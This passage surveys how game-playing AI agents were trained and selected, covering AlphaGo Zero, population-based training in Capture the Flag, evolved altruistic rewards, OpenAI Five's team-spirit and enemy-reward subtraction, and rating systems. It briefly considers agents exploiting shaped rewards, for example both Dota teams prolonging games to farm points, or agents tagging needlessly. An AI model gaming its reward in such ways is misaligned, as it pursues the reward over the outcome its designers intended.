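Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player gets a head start. He also notes that it lets the program learn from positions where the winner is no longer in doubt. He did not train a version without it, so his results don't show how much it reduced slack play or whether it affected strength. He did test having the network *predict* the final score and the owner of each intersection. Without these predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

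KataGo kept a much looser gate, which required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. If each game is treated as a coin toss, an equally strong network would pass slightly more than half the time. Wu did not test KataGo without the gate either.

### Could this training instil hostility?

AlphaGo Zero could not learn to be hostile towards a particular opponent from game to game. In self-play, the same network chose moves for both sides. Its input consisted of each side's stones in the current position and the previous seven, plus the colour to play. Nothing in the input identified the opponent or carried over from earlier games.

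In the gate's test games, two versions competed for a single place, as Pollack and Blair's champion and challenger had. This didn't change which moves were best, because Go is also zero-sum. The loser of a test match lost only its chance to generate training games, and a move could affect that only by changing who won.

Capturing stones is perhaps the closest thing in Go to hurting an opponent. Silver and colleagues show a self-play game from three hours into training in which AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on captures, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of influence and territory. These are single games chosen as illustrations, but the change is consistent with a reward that gives captures no value unless they help to win.

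AlphaGo Zero loses no reward by giving away spare points, so its slack moves aren't evidence of kindness either. KataGo benefits from taking those points, but its larger wins aren't evidence of hostility, because the score in Go, like the result, is zero-sum. AlphaGo Zero would have to be modified to play a game that could separate these motives, since its network can only choose to place a stone on one of 361 points or pass.

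## Population-based training and evolved rewards in Capture the Flag, 2017 to 2019

DeepMind fixed AlphaGo Zero's reward in advance, so winning changed only how the program played. In 2018 the company trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team video game, and let selection by winning change their rewards too. The selection method, population-based training (PBT), came from a 2017 project on choosing training settings.

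### Train, rank, copy, perturb

These settings, called hyperparameters, control how a network learns. The learning rate, for example, sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. Developers often choose hyperparameters by training many networks from start to finish, each with different values, and keeping the best one. Most of the computation goes into networks they discard. Each network also usually keeps the same values throughout, even if others would work better later in training.

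Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, also train many networks at once, but let weak ones copy strong ones along the way. Each member of the population repeats four steps:

1. Train for a while with the current hyperparameters.
2. Measure performance.
3. Compare the result with the rest of the population, and if it is poor, copy the parameters and hyperparameters of a better member.
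4. After copying, change the hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8.

One rule for the third step is truncation selection. An agent in the bottom 20 per cent of the population copies an agent drawn at random from the top 20 per cent. In a population of ten, that means the last two copy the first two. Suppose ten agents have these scores in a game that each plays alone:

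| Rank | Agent | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 900 | Continues, and I or J may copy it |
| 2 | B | 610 | Continues, and I or J may copy it |
| 3 to 8 | C to H | 600 down to 550 | Continue unchanged |
| 9 | I | 549 | Copies A or B with equal probability |
| 10 | J | 100 | Copies A or B with equal probability |

If agent I copies agent B, and B's learning rate is 0.001, then agent I continues from B's parameters with a rate of 0.0012 or 0.0008. Because the rule uses only ranks, A's lead of 290 points doesn't give it any more copies than B. Agent I loses everything it has learned because it is one point behind H, just as J does for being 450 points behind.

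Jaderberg and colleagues also used a rule that partly accounts for the size of a lead. It compares an agent's last ten scores with those of another agent chosen at random. The first agent copies the second only if the second's average is higher and the difference is statistically significant.

Under either rule an agent keeps its place by outscoring others, but in most uses of PBT an agent's score doesn't depend on how the others perform. Agent J can't improve its rank by making agent I play worse, because the two never meet. Jaderberg and colleagues scored networks on points in single-player games, the quality of translations and the realism of generated images. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional tasks, the best agent averaged 106 per cent of human performance with PBT, compared with 93 per cent with a random search using the same number of networks. In *A Generalized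 Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), Li, Dalibard and colleagues used PBT to train a model that generates human speech. Selection becomes a contest between agents only when they can affect one another's scores, as they do when the score is a win rate.

Selection can use a different score from the one that training improves. In an example from the 2017 paper, two workers try to maximize $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, with $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ both starting at 0.9. Neither can train on this formula directly. One trains on a version that contains only $\theta_0$ and the other on one that contains only $\theta_1$, so each brings one number to zero and gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the worker with the lower score on the full formula copies the other every four steps and then slightly changes the direction of its training, both reach the maximum of 1.2.

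### Learning from points, selecting on wins

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used this gap between training and selection to produce agents for a modified version of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the team with more flag captures wins. To capture a flag, a player has to touch it in the other team's base and carry it home, and their own flag must be there when they arrive. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base after a delay.

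The agents saw only the screen and their points, and chose an action 15 times a second, or 4,500 times a game. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. Training discounted rewards by 1 per cent per step of delay, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 22 per cent of its value, and at the start of a game the final result counted for practically nothing.

Each agent therefore learned from an internal reward, a set of weights on 13 game events, instead of from the final result. The designers chose the sign of each weight, and each agent started with weights of random size between 0.1 and 10. The table compares these signs with the points Quake awards by default.

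| Event | Starting sign | Quake's points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | + | 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who doesn't | + | 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | - | 0 |
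| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | - | 0 |

Training and selection then had different objectives. For agent $p$, with reward weights $\mathbf{w}_p$ and other hyperparameters $\phi_p$, they were

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p) = \mathbb{P}(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins}).$$

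In the inner loop, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi_p$ to maximize discounted internal reward. The weights $\mathbf{w}_p$ convert the game event $\rho_{p,t}$ at step $t$ into a reward, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. In the outer loop, PBT searches for the weights and hyperparameters that make the resulting policy win most often.

DeepMind trained 30 agents in parallel, each for about 450,000 games. For each game, the system picked one agent at random, then three more, favouring those of similar skill. It was about 18 times as likely to choose an evenly matched agent as one that the first agent would beat 90 per cent of the time. It then split the four into teams at random, so two agents could be opponents in one game and teammates in the next.

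The outer loop compared agents in pairs, whereas truncation selection ranks the whole population. For each agent, the system periodically drew another and used their Elo ratings to estimate how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. Under the rule in the 2018 preprint, "the losing agent" copies the better one if an agent's estimated chance of winning is below 70 per cent. Taken literally, this would apply to an agent with a 60 per cent chance, which is the stronger of the two. More plausibly, the weaker agent copied the stronger when the stronger had at least a 70 per cent chance, but the preprint doesn't make this clear. On any reading, a win by one flag counts the same as a win by 16.

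The copying agent took over the other's policy, reward weights and hyperparameters. Inherited values then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. If this chance applied to each value independently, about half of copies kept all 13 reward weights unchanged. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before it could change again, which gave it time to learn from its new rewards.

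### How strong the agents became

Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with several reduced versions of the method to see which parts mattered. They also counted how many flags a team of two copies of an agent could collect in a match without opponents. This measured performance in absolute terms, whereas DeepMind had selected the agents by their performance relative to other agents.

| Training opponents | Reward | Network | Flags per match |
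|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Quake's points | Standard | 9 |
| Population | Quake's points | Standard | 14 |
| Population | Evolved weights | Standard | 23 |
| Population | Evolved weights | Fast and slow parts | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, and agents with evolved weights collected 23 flags, compared with 14. Some of that gain may have come from covering more events rather than from evolution, because Quake gives no points for seven of the 13 events, while the evolved weights covered all 13 from the start. A version that kept its random starting weights throughout would have separated the two effects, but the preprint doesn't report one. Agents that trained on this task alone, with the same network as in the last row, collected 44 flags, so the agents trained for contests had learned most of the skill.

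Forty people with experience of such games played a tournament in random teams, with and against the agents. They didn't know which players were human and couldn't talk to one another. When two humans played two agents, the humans captured 16 fewer flags per game on average. A human paired with an agent beat two agents about 5 per cent of the time. DeepMind reports in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

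The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 48 per cent for humans. DeepMind later trained agents that saw everything with a 267-millisecond delay. Strong human players still won only 21 per cent of games against them, so quick reactions weren't the main reason for the agents' success.

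Two professional games testers did better by studying the agents. They played as a team against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map that the agents had not seen in training. The testers noted the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and talked to each other to coordinate captures that avoided those routes. After six hours they could win consistently. When the map changed every game, as it had in the agents' training, the testers found no reliable strategy, and won 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent.

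Training put little pressure on the agents to vary their routes, because their opponents never studied one map for hours. The testers also kept learning between games, while the fixed pair of agents did not.

### How the rewards changed

Jaderberg and colleagues report changes in the relative size of three of the 13 reward weights. Early in training, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Four increases of 20 per cent are enough to double a weight, as they multiply it by about 2.07.

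The rewards may have changed during training because the most useful events to reward depend on how well everyone plays. This is a simpler explanation than selection for winning giving the agents a growing taste for harming opponents, although that would also fit the change. Beginners must learn to fetch the flag before they can score, and defence matters less while their opponents rarely capture it. Once both teams can score, defence matters more, and tagging a flag carrier prevents a capture. The agents' behaviour changed in a similar way, with defence of the home base becoming more common towards the end of training as the penalty for enemy captures grew.

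The reward for tagging also came from the researchers rather than from selection. They made it positive, and because each change multiplied a weight by 1.2 or 0.8, the reward could evolve to be larger or smaller but never negative. Quake's designers had also given points for tags.

An agent copied another's reward weights together with its policy and hyperparameters. A weight could therefore spread because it belonged to an agent that was good for other reasons, such as a better learning rate. To test whether a larger reward for tagging increased wins, an experimenter would have to change only that weight and retrain the agents.

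The Capture the Flag agents still give more reason for concern than AlphaGo Zero, which was rewarded for winning but not for capturing stones. They got a reward for every tag, so they might have learned to tag opponents even when it didn't help. The test without opponents couldn't show whether they had, because there was nobody to tag. It could be tested with a game in which tagging brings no benefit or puts the tagger at a disadvantage.

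The available counts give little sign of excessive tagging. In DeepMind's comparison of average events per game, the delayed agents tagged about as often as humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. The preprint describes the changing reward weights of different agents, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about those agents. The weights also show only what training reinforced, which may differ from what the agents came to value.

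### The same machinery, cooperative rewards

Evolved rewards can also make agents help one another. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind applied the training framework from Capture the Flag to a population of 50 agents that played five at a time. They selected agents by individual points, smoothed over many games, rather than by wins.

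The experiments used two general-sum games about collecting apples, each worth one point. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if a distant body of water gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so players who pick them as fast as possible soon have none. In both, an agent can give up one point to tag another, which then loses 50, so agents can punish those that don't contribute.

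Each agent's reward was its own points $r_i^E$ plus an internal reward from a small network:

$$r_i = r_i^E + \mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists what each of the five players has recently earned, with the agent's own earnings first. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. PBT evolved $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, which determine how other players' earnings affect the agent's reward. It changed them by adding or subtracting 0.1, so they could change sign, unlike the weights in Capture the Flag. An agent could therefore evolve to be rewarded for other players' earnings.

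Whether it did so depended on whom it played and how PBT scored its reward network.

| Reward network | Choice of players | Score for the reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | About 0 points per group in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators together | None | No better |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own points | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
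| One per agent | Cooperators together | The agent's own points | Very high in both |
| Shared by all five players | Random | The group's total points | About equally high |

Suppose, for example, that cleaning in Cleanup loses an agent 3 points in missed apples but gives every player, including the cleaner, 1 point.

| Group | Each cleaner | Each other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaners | | 0 | 0 |
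| One cleaner | -2 | 1 | 2 |
| Four cleaners | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Five cleaners | 2 | | 10 |

An agent gets two more points by not cleaning, whatever the other four do. When groups are random, selection on individual points therefore favours reward networks that make agents leave the cleaning to others. If cleaners play only with cleaners, they get two points each while the other agents get none, so the same rule favours cleaning.

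Another way to remove the advantage of exploiting others is to give all five players the same internal reward network. PBT scores this network on the group's total, which is 10 if the network makes everyone clean and 0 if nobody does, so it can't do well by making one agent live off another's work. Wang and colleagues still selected the policies on individual points, so cooperation didn't require selecting every part of the agent on the group's results.

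The two successful arrangements needed information or control that is often unavailable. To group cooperators, the system counted how often each agent cleaned in Cleanup, or checked whether the agent took less than the average in Harvest. The reward networks also had accurate data on every player's earnings. A version that used players' expected future earnings instead of recent ones did worse and was less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict those earnings.

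The evolved networks differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as simply rewarding an agent for what other agents earn. In Harvest, the two output weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed to discourage others from taking too many apples.

Agents with their own reward networks tagged one another more in Harvest than agents with a shared network based on recent earnings. Schaffer's calculation suggests that selection on points gave them almost no incentive to tag. The tagger loses 1 point and lowers the average of the other 49 agents by about 1.02, so it gains only 0.02 points relative to them. If selection had depended on an agent's average lead over the other four players in its game, the same tag would have increased that lead by 11.5 points. Selecting on that lead or on wins would have tested whether the same reward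 networks could also evolve to favour harm, but Wang and colleagues did not try either.

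## OpenAI Five: team spirit and subtracting the enemy's reward, 2018 to 2019

DeepMind trained its Capture the Flag agents on points for particular events and adjusted those points by selecting agents that won. OpenAI chose the points itself when it trained agents for Dota 2, another team video game. It then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each agent's own, so an agent could do better by earning more or by making the other team earn less.

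In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy's base. Each player controls a character called a hero, while small computer-controlled fighters called creeps leave both bases along three paths called lanes. Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience, largely from killing creeps and enemy heroes. A game takes about 45 minutes, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

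*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, an agent made of five copies of one neural network. Each copy controlled one hero and chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game. The copies could not send one another messages, but they all received nearly the same data about everything their team could see. OpenAI supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left some decisions, such as which items to buy, to hand-written rules.

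### Choosing opponents from the past

OpenAI Five learned entirely from self-play, starting with random parameters. In 80 per cent of training games the latest version played itself, and in the other 20 per cent it played an older version. An agent that only has to beat its latest predecessor can forget what it learned earlier. OpenAI called this "strategy collapse" and included the older opponents to prevent it.

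The system favoured old versions that could still win. Each of the $N$ versions in the pool had a quality score $q_i$, and the system chose version $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

Whenever the current agent beat version $i$, the system lowered that version's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

If the old version won, its score stayed the same. The current agent joined the pool at regular intervals, with a score equal to the highest score already in it.

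Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for some versions playing more often than others. If the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $b_i$, the version's score falls on average by $p_i b_i \times \eta/(N p_i) = \eta b_i/N$ per game against the pool, so the fall depends only on how often the agent beats that version. In a pool of 100, the score of a version that always loses would drop by 0.0001 per game, and that of a version that wins half the time by 0.00005. If both started with the same score, after 20,000 games the system would be about 2.7 times as likely to choose the stronger one.

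OpenAI Five's developers did some selection by hand, without an automatic gate like AlphaGo Zero's or a population of rivals. They measured new versions against earlier agents using TrueSkill, a rating system that turns game results into a skill number. If the rating fell while they were introducing a new action, they reversed the change and tried again more slowly. In a Reddit question session in April 2019, team member nadipity said they also compared win rates to decide which items the heroes should buy.

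### The points for each event

OpenAI wanted an agent that won, but rewarding only wins made learning slow. In the one-against-one version of Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) found that an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best agent.

Berner and colleagues repeated the test with full teams in a small training run. The agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it again needed far more games than an agent trained with detailed rewards. It played the opening worse but coordinated fights later in the game, so a reward for winning can teach some teamwork by itself.

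OpenAI Five also got rewards for events that human Dota 2 players generally consider good or bad. The designers set the amounts at the start of the project and changed them little.

| Effect | Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps own side | Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero |
| Helps own side | Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero |
| Helps own side | Spending 100 gold on items | 0.06 | The hero |
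| Helps own side | Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Helps own side | Going from no mana (energy for spells) to full | 0.75 | The hero |
| Helps own side | Last hit, the blow that kills a creep | -0.16 | The hero |
| Helps own side | Gaining the Aegis, which revives its holder | 5 | Every teammate |
| Hurts own side | Dying | -1 | The hero |
| Hurts own side | Losing the courier, which carries items | -2 | Every teammate |
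| Hurts own side | Each second outside an assigned lane | -0.15 | The hero |
| Hurts the enemy | Killing an enemy hero | -0.6 | The hero |
| Hurts the enemy | Killing a friendly creep before the enemy can | 0.15 | The hero |
| Hurts the enemy | Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every teammate |
| Hurts the enemy | Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Every teammate |
| Hurts the enemy | Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every teammate |
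| Hurts the enemy | Destroying the last barracks | 4 extra | Every teammate |
| Hurts the enemy | Taking all the ancient's health | 5 | Every teammate |
| Decides the game | Winning | 5 | Every teammate |

The entries for last hits and for killing heroes are negative because both already bring a lot of gold and experience, so OpenAI reduced the reward for killing enemy heroes instead of adding a bonus. A last hit is still worth about 0.4 in total. The largest rewards for hurting the enemy were for destroying buildings, which is also how a team wins. Killing a friendly creep comes closest to harm for its own sake, since its purpose is to leave less for the enemy.

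Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that most of the reward would otherwise come near the end. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. A last hit worth 0.4 at the start of a game is worth about 0.05 after 40 minutes.

### Team spirit

Many of these rewards go to a single hero, but the whole team wins or loses. OpenAI used a number called team spirit, $\tau$, to set how far heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and its team averages $\bar\rho$, the hero's reward becomes

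$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

At $\tau = 0$ each hero keeps the reward it earns, and at $\tau = 1$ all five get the same reward. Suppose a hero can die in place of a teammate. Doing so lowers its reward by 1 point at $\tau = 0$ but makes no difference to its reward at $\tau = 1$, because the team loses one hero either way and all five share the loss.

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted $\tau = 1$ because their goal was the team's success. Early in training, however, full sharing makes it hard to learn which actions were good. A hero that fights well may still get a poor reward because its four teammates fought badly. For OpenAI Five, $\tau$ therefore started at 0.3 and later rose to 1. In the version OpenAI described in June 2018, it rose from 0 to 1.

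Small training runs with different team spirit values supported starting low. A value of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 reached the higher ratings in the comparison fastest. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later, but their comparison could not test this because it stopped at a TrueSkill rating of 175, below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions.

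Irpan (2018), a machine learning researcher, noted that only team spirit directly encouraged teamwork, and at first found it interesting that a single number was enough. He was less surprised after considering that each copy of the network had detailed data on its teammates. For example, if a teammate had just lost mana and one of its spells was recharging, the teammate had probably cast that spell.

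OpenAI also briefly chose team spirit at random for each game and gave the network its value, hoping to encourage both selfish and selfless play. This didn't help, and it left 128 unneeded parameters in the network. A team member later discovered by accident that setting them to zero produced a version that won about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered one. Selection by win rate could have found this improvement. Berner and colleagues think training missed it because the average shaped reward, from the events in the table, barely changed.

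### Why OpenAI subtracted the enemy's reward

Without subtraction, both teams could earn more by making the game longer. If they put off attacking each other for ten minutes and each hero used the time to land 20 more last hits, at 0.4 points each, every hero would earn 8 more points before the reduction for game time. One team would still win in the end, so the players would lose little except time by waiting.

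Two human teams would have to trust each other to do this. In self-play, the same network usually controls both teams, so a change that makes one side slower to attack does the same to the other. In their backgammon experiment, Pollack and Blair had worried about similar arrangements, where neither side had a reason to change.

OpenAI therefore subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, to stop the agents from "finding positive-sum situations". Together with team spirit, this gives

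$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho_{\text{own}} - \bar\rho_{\text{enemy}}.$$

The ten heroes' rewards now always add up to zero. If every hero earns 8 more points from a longer game, the enemy's average also rises by 8, so nobody gains. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without this subtraction, so it is unclear how often the agents would have prolonged games.

Subtraction also gave heroes a direct reason to make their enemies worse off. Each enemy hero's earnings count with a weight of $-1/5$, much as each rival's payoff does in Schaffer's formula for small populations. Schaffer's weight comes from competition for survival, whereas OpenAI wrote its weight into the reward.

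### How team spirit affects denial

Suppose a hero can either land a last hit worth a reward of 0.4 or stop an enemy from collecting 500 gold, which would have earned that enemy 3.0. Stopping the enemy lowers the enemy team's average reward by 0.6, so every hero on the other side gains 0.6 at any level of team spirit. The last hit earns the hero 0.4 if it keeps the whole reward, but only 0.08 if it shares the reward equally with its four teammates.

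| Reward to the hero | $\tau = 0$ | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 0.8$ | $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hit worth 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Denying an enemy 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Denying an enemy 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Denying an enemy 3.0 is always the better choice here, but its value rises with team spirit from 1.5 to 7.5 times that of the last hit. With a smaller denial, team spirit can change which action earns the hero more reward. Denying an enemy 1.0, for example, is worth more than the last hit only when $\tau$ is above 0.625.

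This happens because denying an enemy a point benefits all five teammates. A hero without team spirit counts only its own fifth of that benefit, so it values gaining a point five times as much as denying one to an enemy. With full team spirit, it values the two equally, and values a teammate's point as much as its own. Raising team spirit therefore made heroes more willing to give up their own gains to help a teammate or hold back an enemy.

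With full team spirit, Dota 2 becomes a zero-sum game between two teams, each rewarded for its lead over the other. Any preference for causing harm would therefore be as hard to detect from a hero's play as in Go.

### Results against people

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional teams at The International, Dota 2's world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions, 2-0, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions in an esport. In a post about the match, OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation. The new version won 99.9 per cent of games against the August version.

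From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena, because a match against one team does not show how an agent will cope with unusual strategies. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. The wins include 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, often because they were losing. Without these games, its win rate was 99.0 per cent.

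The losses suggest that OpenAI Five did have weaknesses. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, but that one team won ten games. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked.

A press report, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, describes the team's ten wins as a streak and attributes them to split-pushing, or attacking buildings in one lane while the opponents are busy elsewhere. With only a 1 per cent chance in each game, ten wins in a row would have been practically impossible, so the team was either exceptionally strong or had found a weakness that training against past versions had not removed. But Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had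 found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-written game programs.

### Rerun

OpenAI changed the network, the training settings and the version of Dota 2 many times during OpenAI Five's ten months of training. Each time, it adapted the trained network instead of starting again. To check how much time and computation this saved, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final network and game. After two months and about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computation, Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. At that pace, starting again after each of the twenty or so major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten.

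Rerun's team spirit started at 0.3 and rose only to 0.8, because Rerun overtook OpenAI Five before the planned increase to 1. Rerun thus didn't need full team spirit to overtake OpenAI Five. This doesn't show that 0.8 was better than 1, since OpenAI Five also had to adapt to changes in the game and network.

When Rerun's heroes began using Divine Rapier, an item that a hero drops on dying and an enemy can pick up, their reward and rating initially fell. Their rating without the item kept improving. OpenAI Five had learned to use the item without such a fall. Berner and colleagues suggest that this was because OpenAI had added the item after team spirit reached 1. A valuable item that can pass from one hero to another may make individual rewards less predictable, but they did not test this explanation.

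### How OpenAI Five played

Early in training, OpenAI Five chose large group fights over collecting resources for later. It won quickly if it got ahead, often in under 20 minutes, but could not recover if it fell behind. Later it gathered resources when behind and concentrated them in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still relied heavily on group fights. It also moved heroes around the map more than human players did, and attacked more readily with a badly injured hero when the risk was worthwhile.

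Berner and colleagues caution that this style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. Subtracting the enemy's reward may have encouraged fights, for example, because an enemy hero's death lowers that hero's reward by 1 and therefore raises each of its opponents' rewards by 0.2. But fighting also wins games, and how much the subtraction contributed to the style is unknown.

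The June 2018 version repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane. OpenAI noted that this was also the prevailing tactic among professionals, who play to win and aren't rewarded for reducing their opponents' gold. Measured in gold, the tactic can look like spite, since a team gives up income to reduce its opponents' income.

Professional commentator Blitz said playing against OpenAI Five felt like facing "five selfless players". OpenAI Five could also play alongside humans, although it had trained only with copies of itself. Sheever, a Dota 2 presenter who played with it, recalled that a hero on her team had given its life for her. OpenAI was surprised by how well it cooperated with humans, but in the session that nadipity hosted, a colleague said they had not yet fully studied the cooperative games.

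The network's input labelled each unit as friendly, neutral or hostile, so the network could treat a human teammate's hero like one controlled by another copy of itself. Its helpfulness may therefore have depended on that label. The humans it helped were its teammates against an enemy team, so these games did not test whether it would help an opponent when both teams could gain.

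## Ratings as the measure of fitness: Elo, TrueSkill and Nash averaging, to 2026

OpenAI used TrueSkill ratings to check whether changes to OpenAI Five had helped, and DeepMind used Elo ratings to decide which Capture the Flag agents should copy others. Such ratings let a developer compare agents that have never played each other. If a rating also determines which agents are kept, selection favours whatever raises it. Depending on the rating, that could be beating common opponents, beating strong ones, or being rated in a pool with a favourable mix of agents.

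### Elo and TrueSkill

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, predicts that a player with rating $r_i$ will beat a player with rating $r_j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

After the game, the first player's rating changes by

$$K\,(S_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is often 16 or 32. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. A player rated 1,600 should beat one rated 1,400 about 76 per cent of the time. With $K = 32$, a win adds 7.7 points to the stronger player's rating, and a loss costs 24.3.

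In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues note that only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted chance of winning. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no absolute zero. If all the agents in a closed pool improve equally, their ratings stay the same. DeepMind therefore needed results against humans to interpret AlphaGo Zero's rating.

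TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel developed at Microsoft, describes each player's skill by a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. New players usually start with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. A player's performance also varies from game to game, with a standard deviation $\beta$ that is usually 4.17. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. Leaving draws aside, team 1 beats team 2 with probability

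$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_{i \in 1}\mu_i - \sum_{j \in 2}\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in 1,2}(\sigma_k^2 + \beta^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in skill into a probability.

The more uncertain a rating is, the more a result changes it. Suppose an established player with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 2 beats a newcomer with the usual starting values. The winner's mean rises by only 0.3, while the newcomer's falls by 5.3 and its uncertainty drops to 6.4. In a team, the most uncertain ratings change the most. In a game with several places, TrueSkill compares each player with the next one in the finishing order. It ignores how many points separated them.

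Like Elo, TrueSkill has no absolute zero, and its ratings depend on which opponents the players have met.

### A second copy of rock

Suppose three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and chance reverses 1 per cent of the results. All three get the same Elo rating. Now suppose a second copy of rock joins them and every pair plays equally often.

| Agent | Average win rate | Elo rating, centred on zero |
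|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0 |
| Copy of rock | 50% | 0 |
| Paper | 66% | +90 |
| Scissors | 34% | -90 |

Paper now leads and scissors comes last, although no strategy has improved. The ratings imply that paper beats scissors 74 per cent of the time, but it wins only 1 per cent of those games. A developer who discards the lowest-rated agent would lose scissors, the only agent that can beat paper.

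Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this could distort population-based training. When a weak agent copies a strong one, any agent that beats the strong one gains another opponent it can beat, so its rating can rise without any change in how it plays.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. With the four agents above, it works like this:

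1. Convert each win rate $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A win rate of 99 per cent becomes 4.6, an even match becomes 0 and a win rate of 1 per cent becomes -4.6.
2. Imagine a second game in which two players each pick an agent, at random if they like, and score its log-odds against the other player's agent.
3. Find a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of the second game. Here it must be one-third paper, one-third scissors and one-third rock, but the two copies of rock can split their third in any way.
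4. If several mixtures qualify, choose the most even one. This gives each copy of rock a weight of one-sixth.
5. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against this mixture.

Paper's rating is $\tfrac16(4.6) + \tfrac16(4.6) - \tfrac13(4.6) = 0$, and the other three agents also get 0. Weighting all four agents equally would give paper 1.15 and scissors -1.15. Adding ten more copies of rock would change these equally weighted averages but leave the Nash averages at 0.

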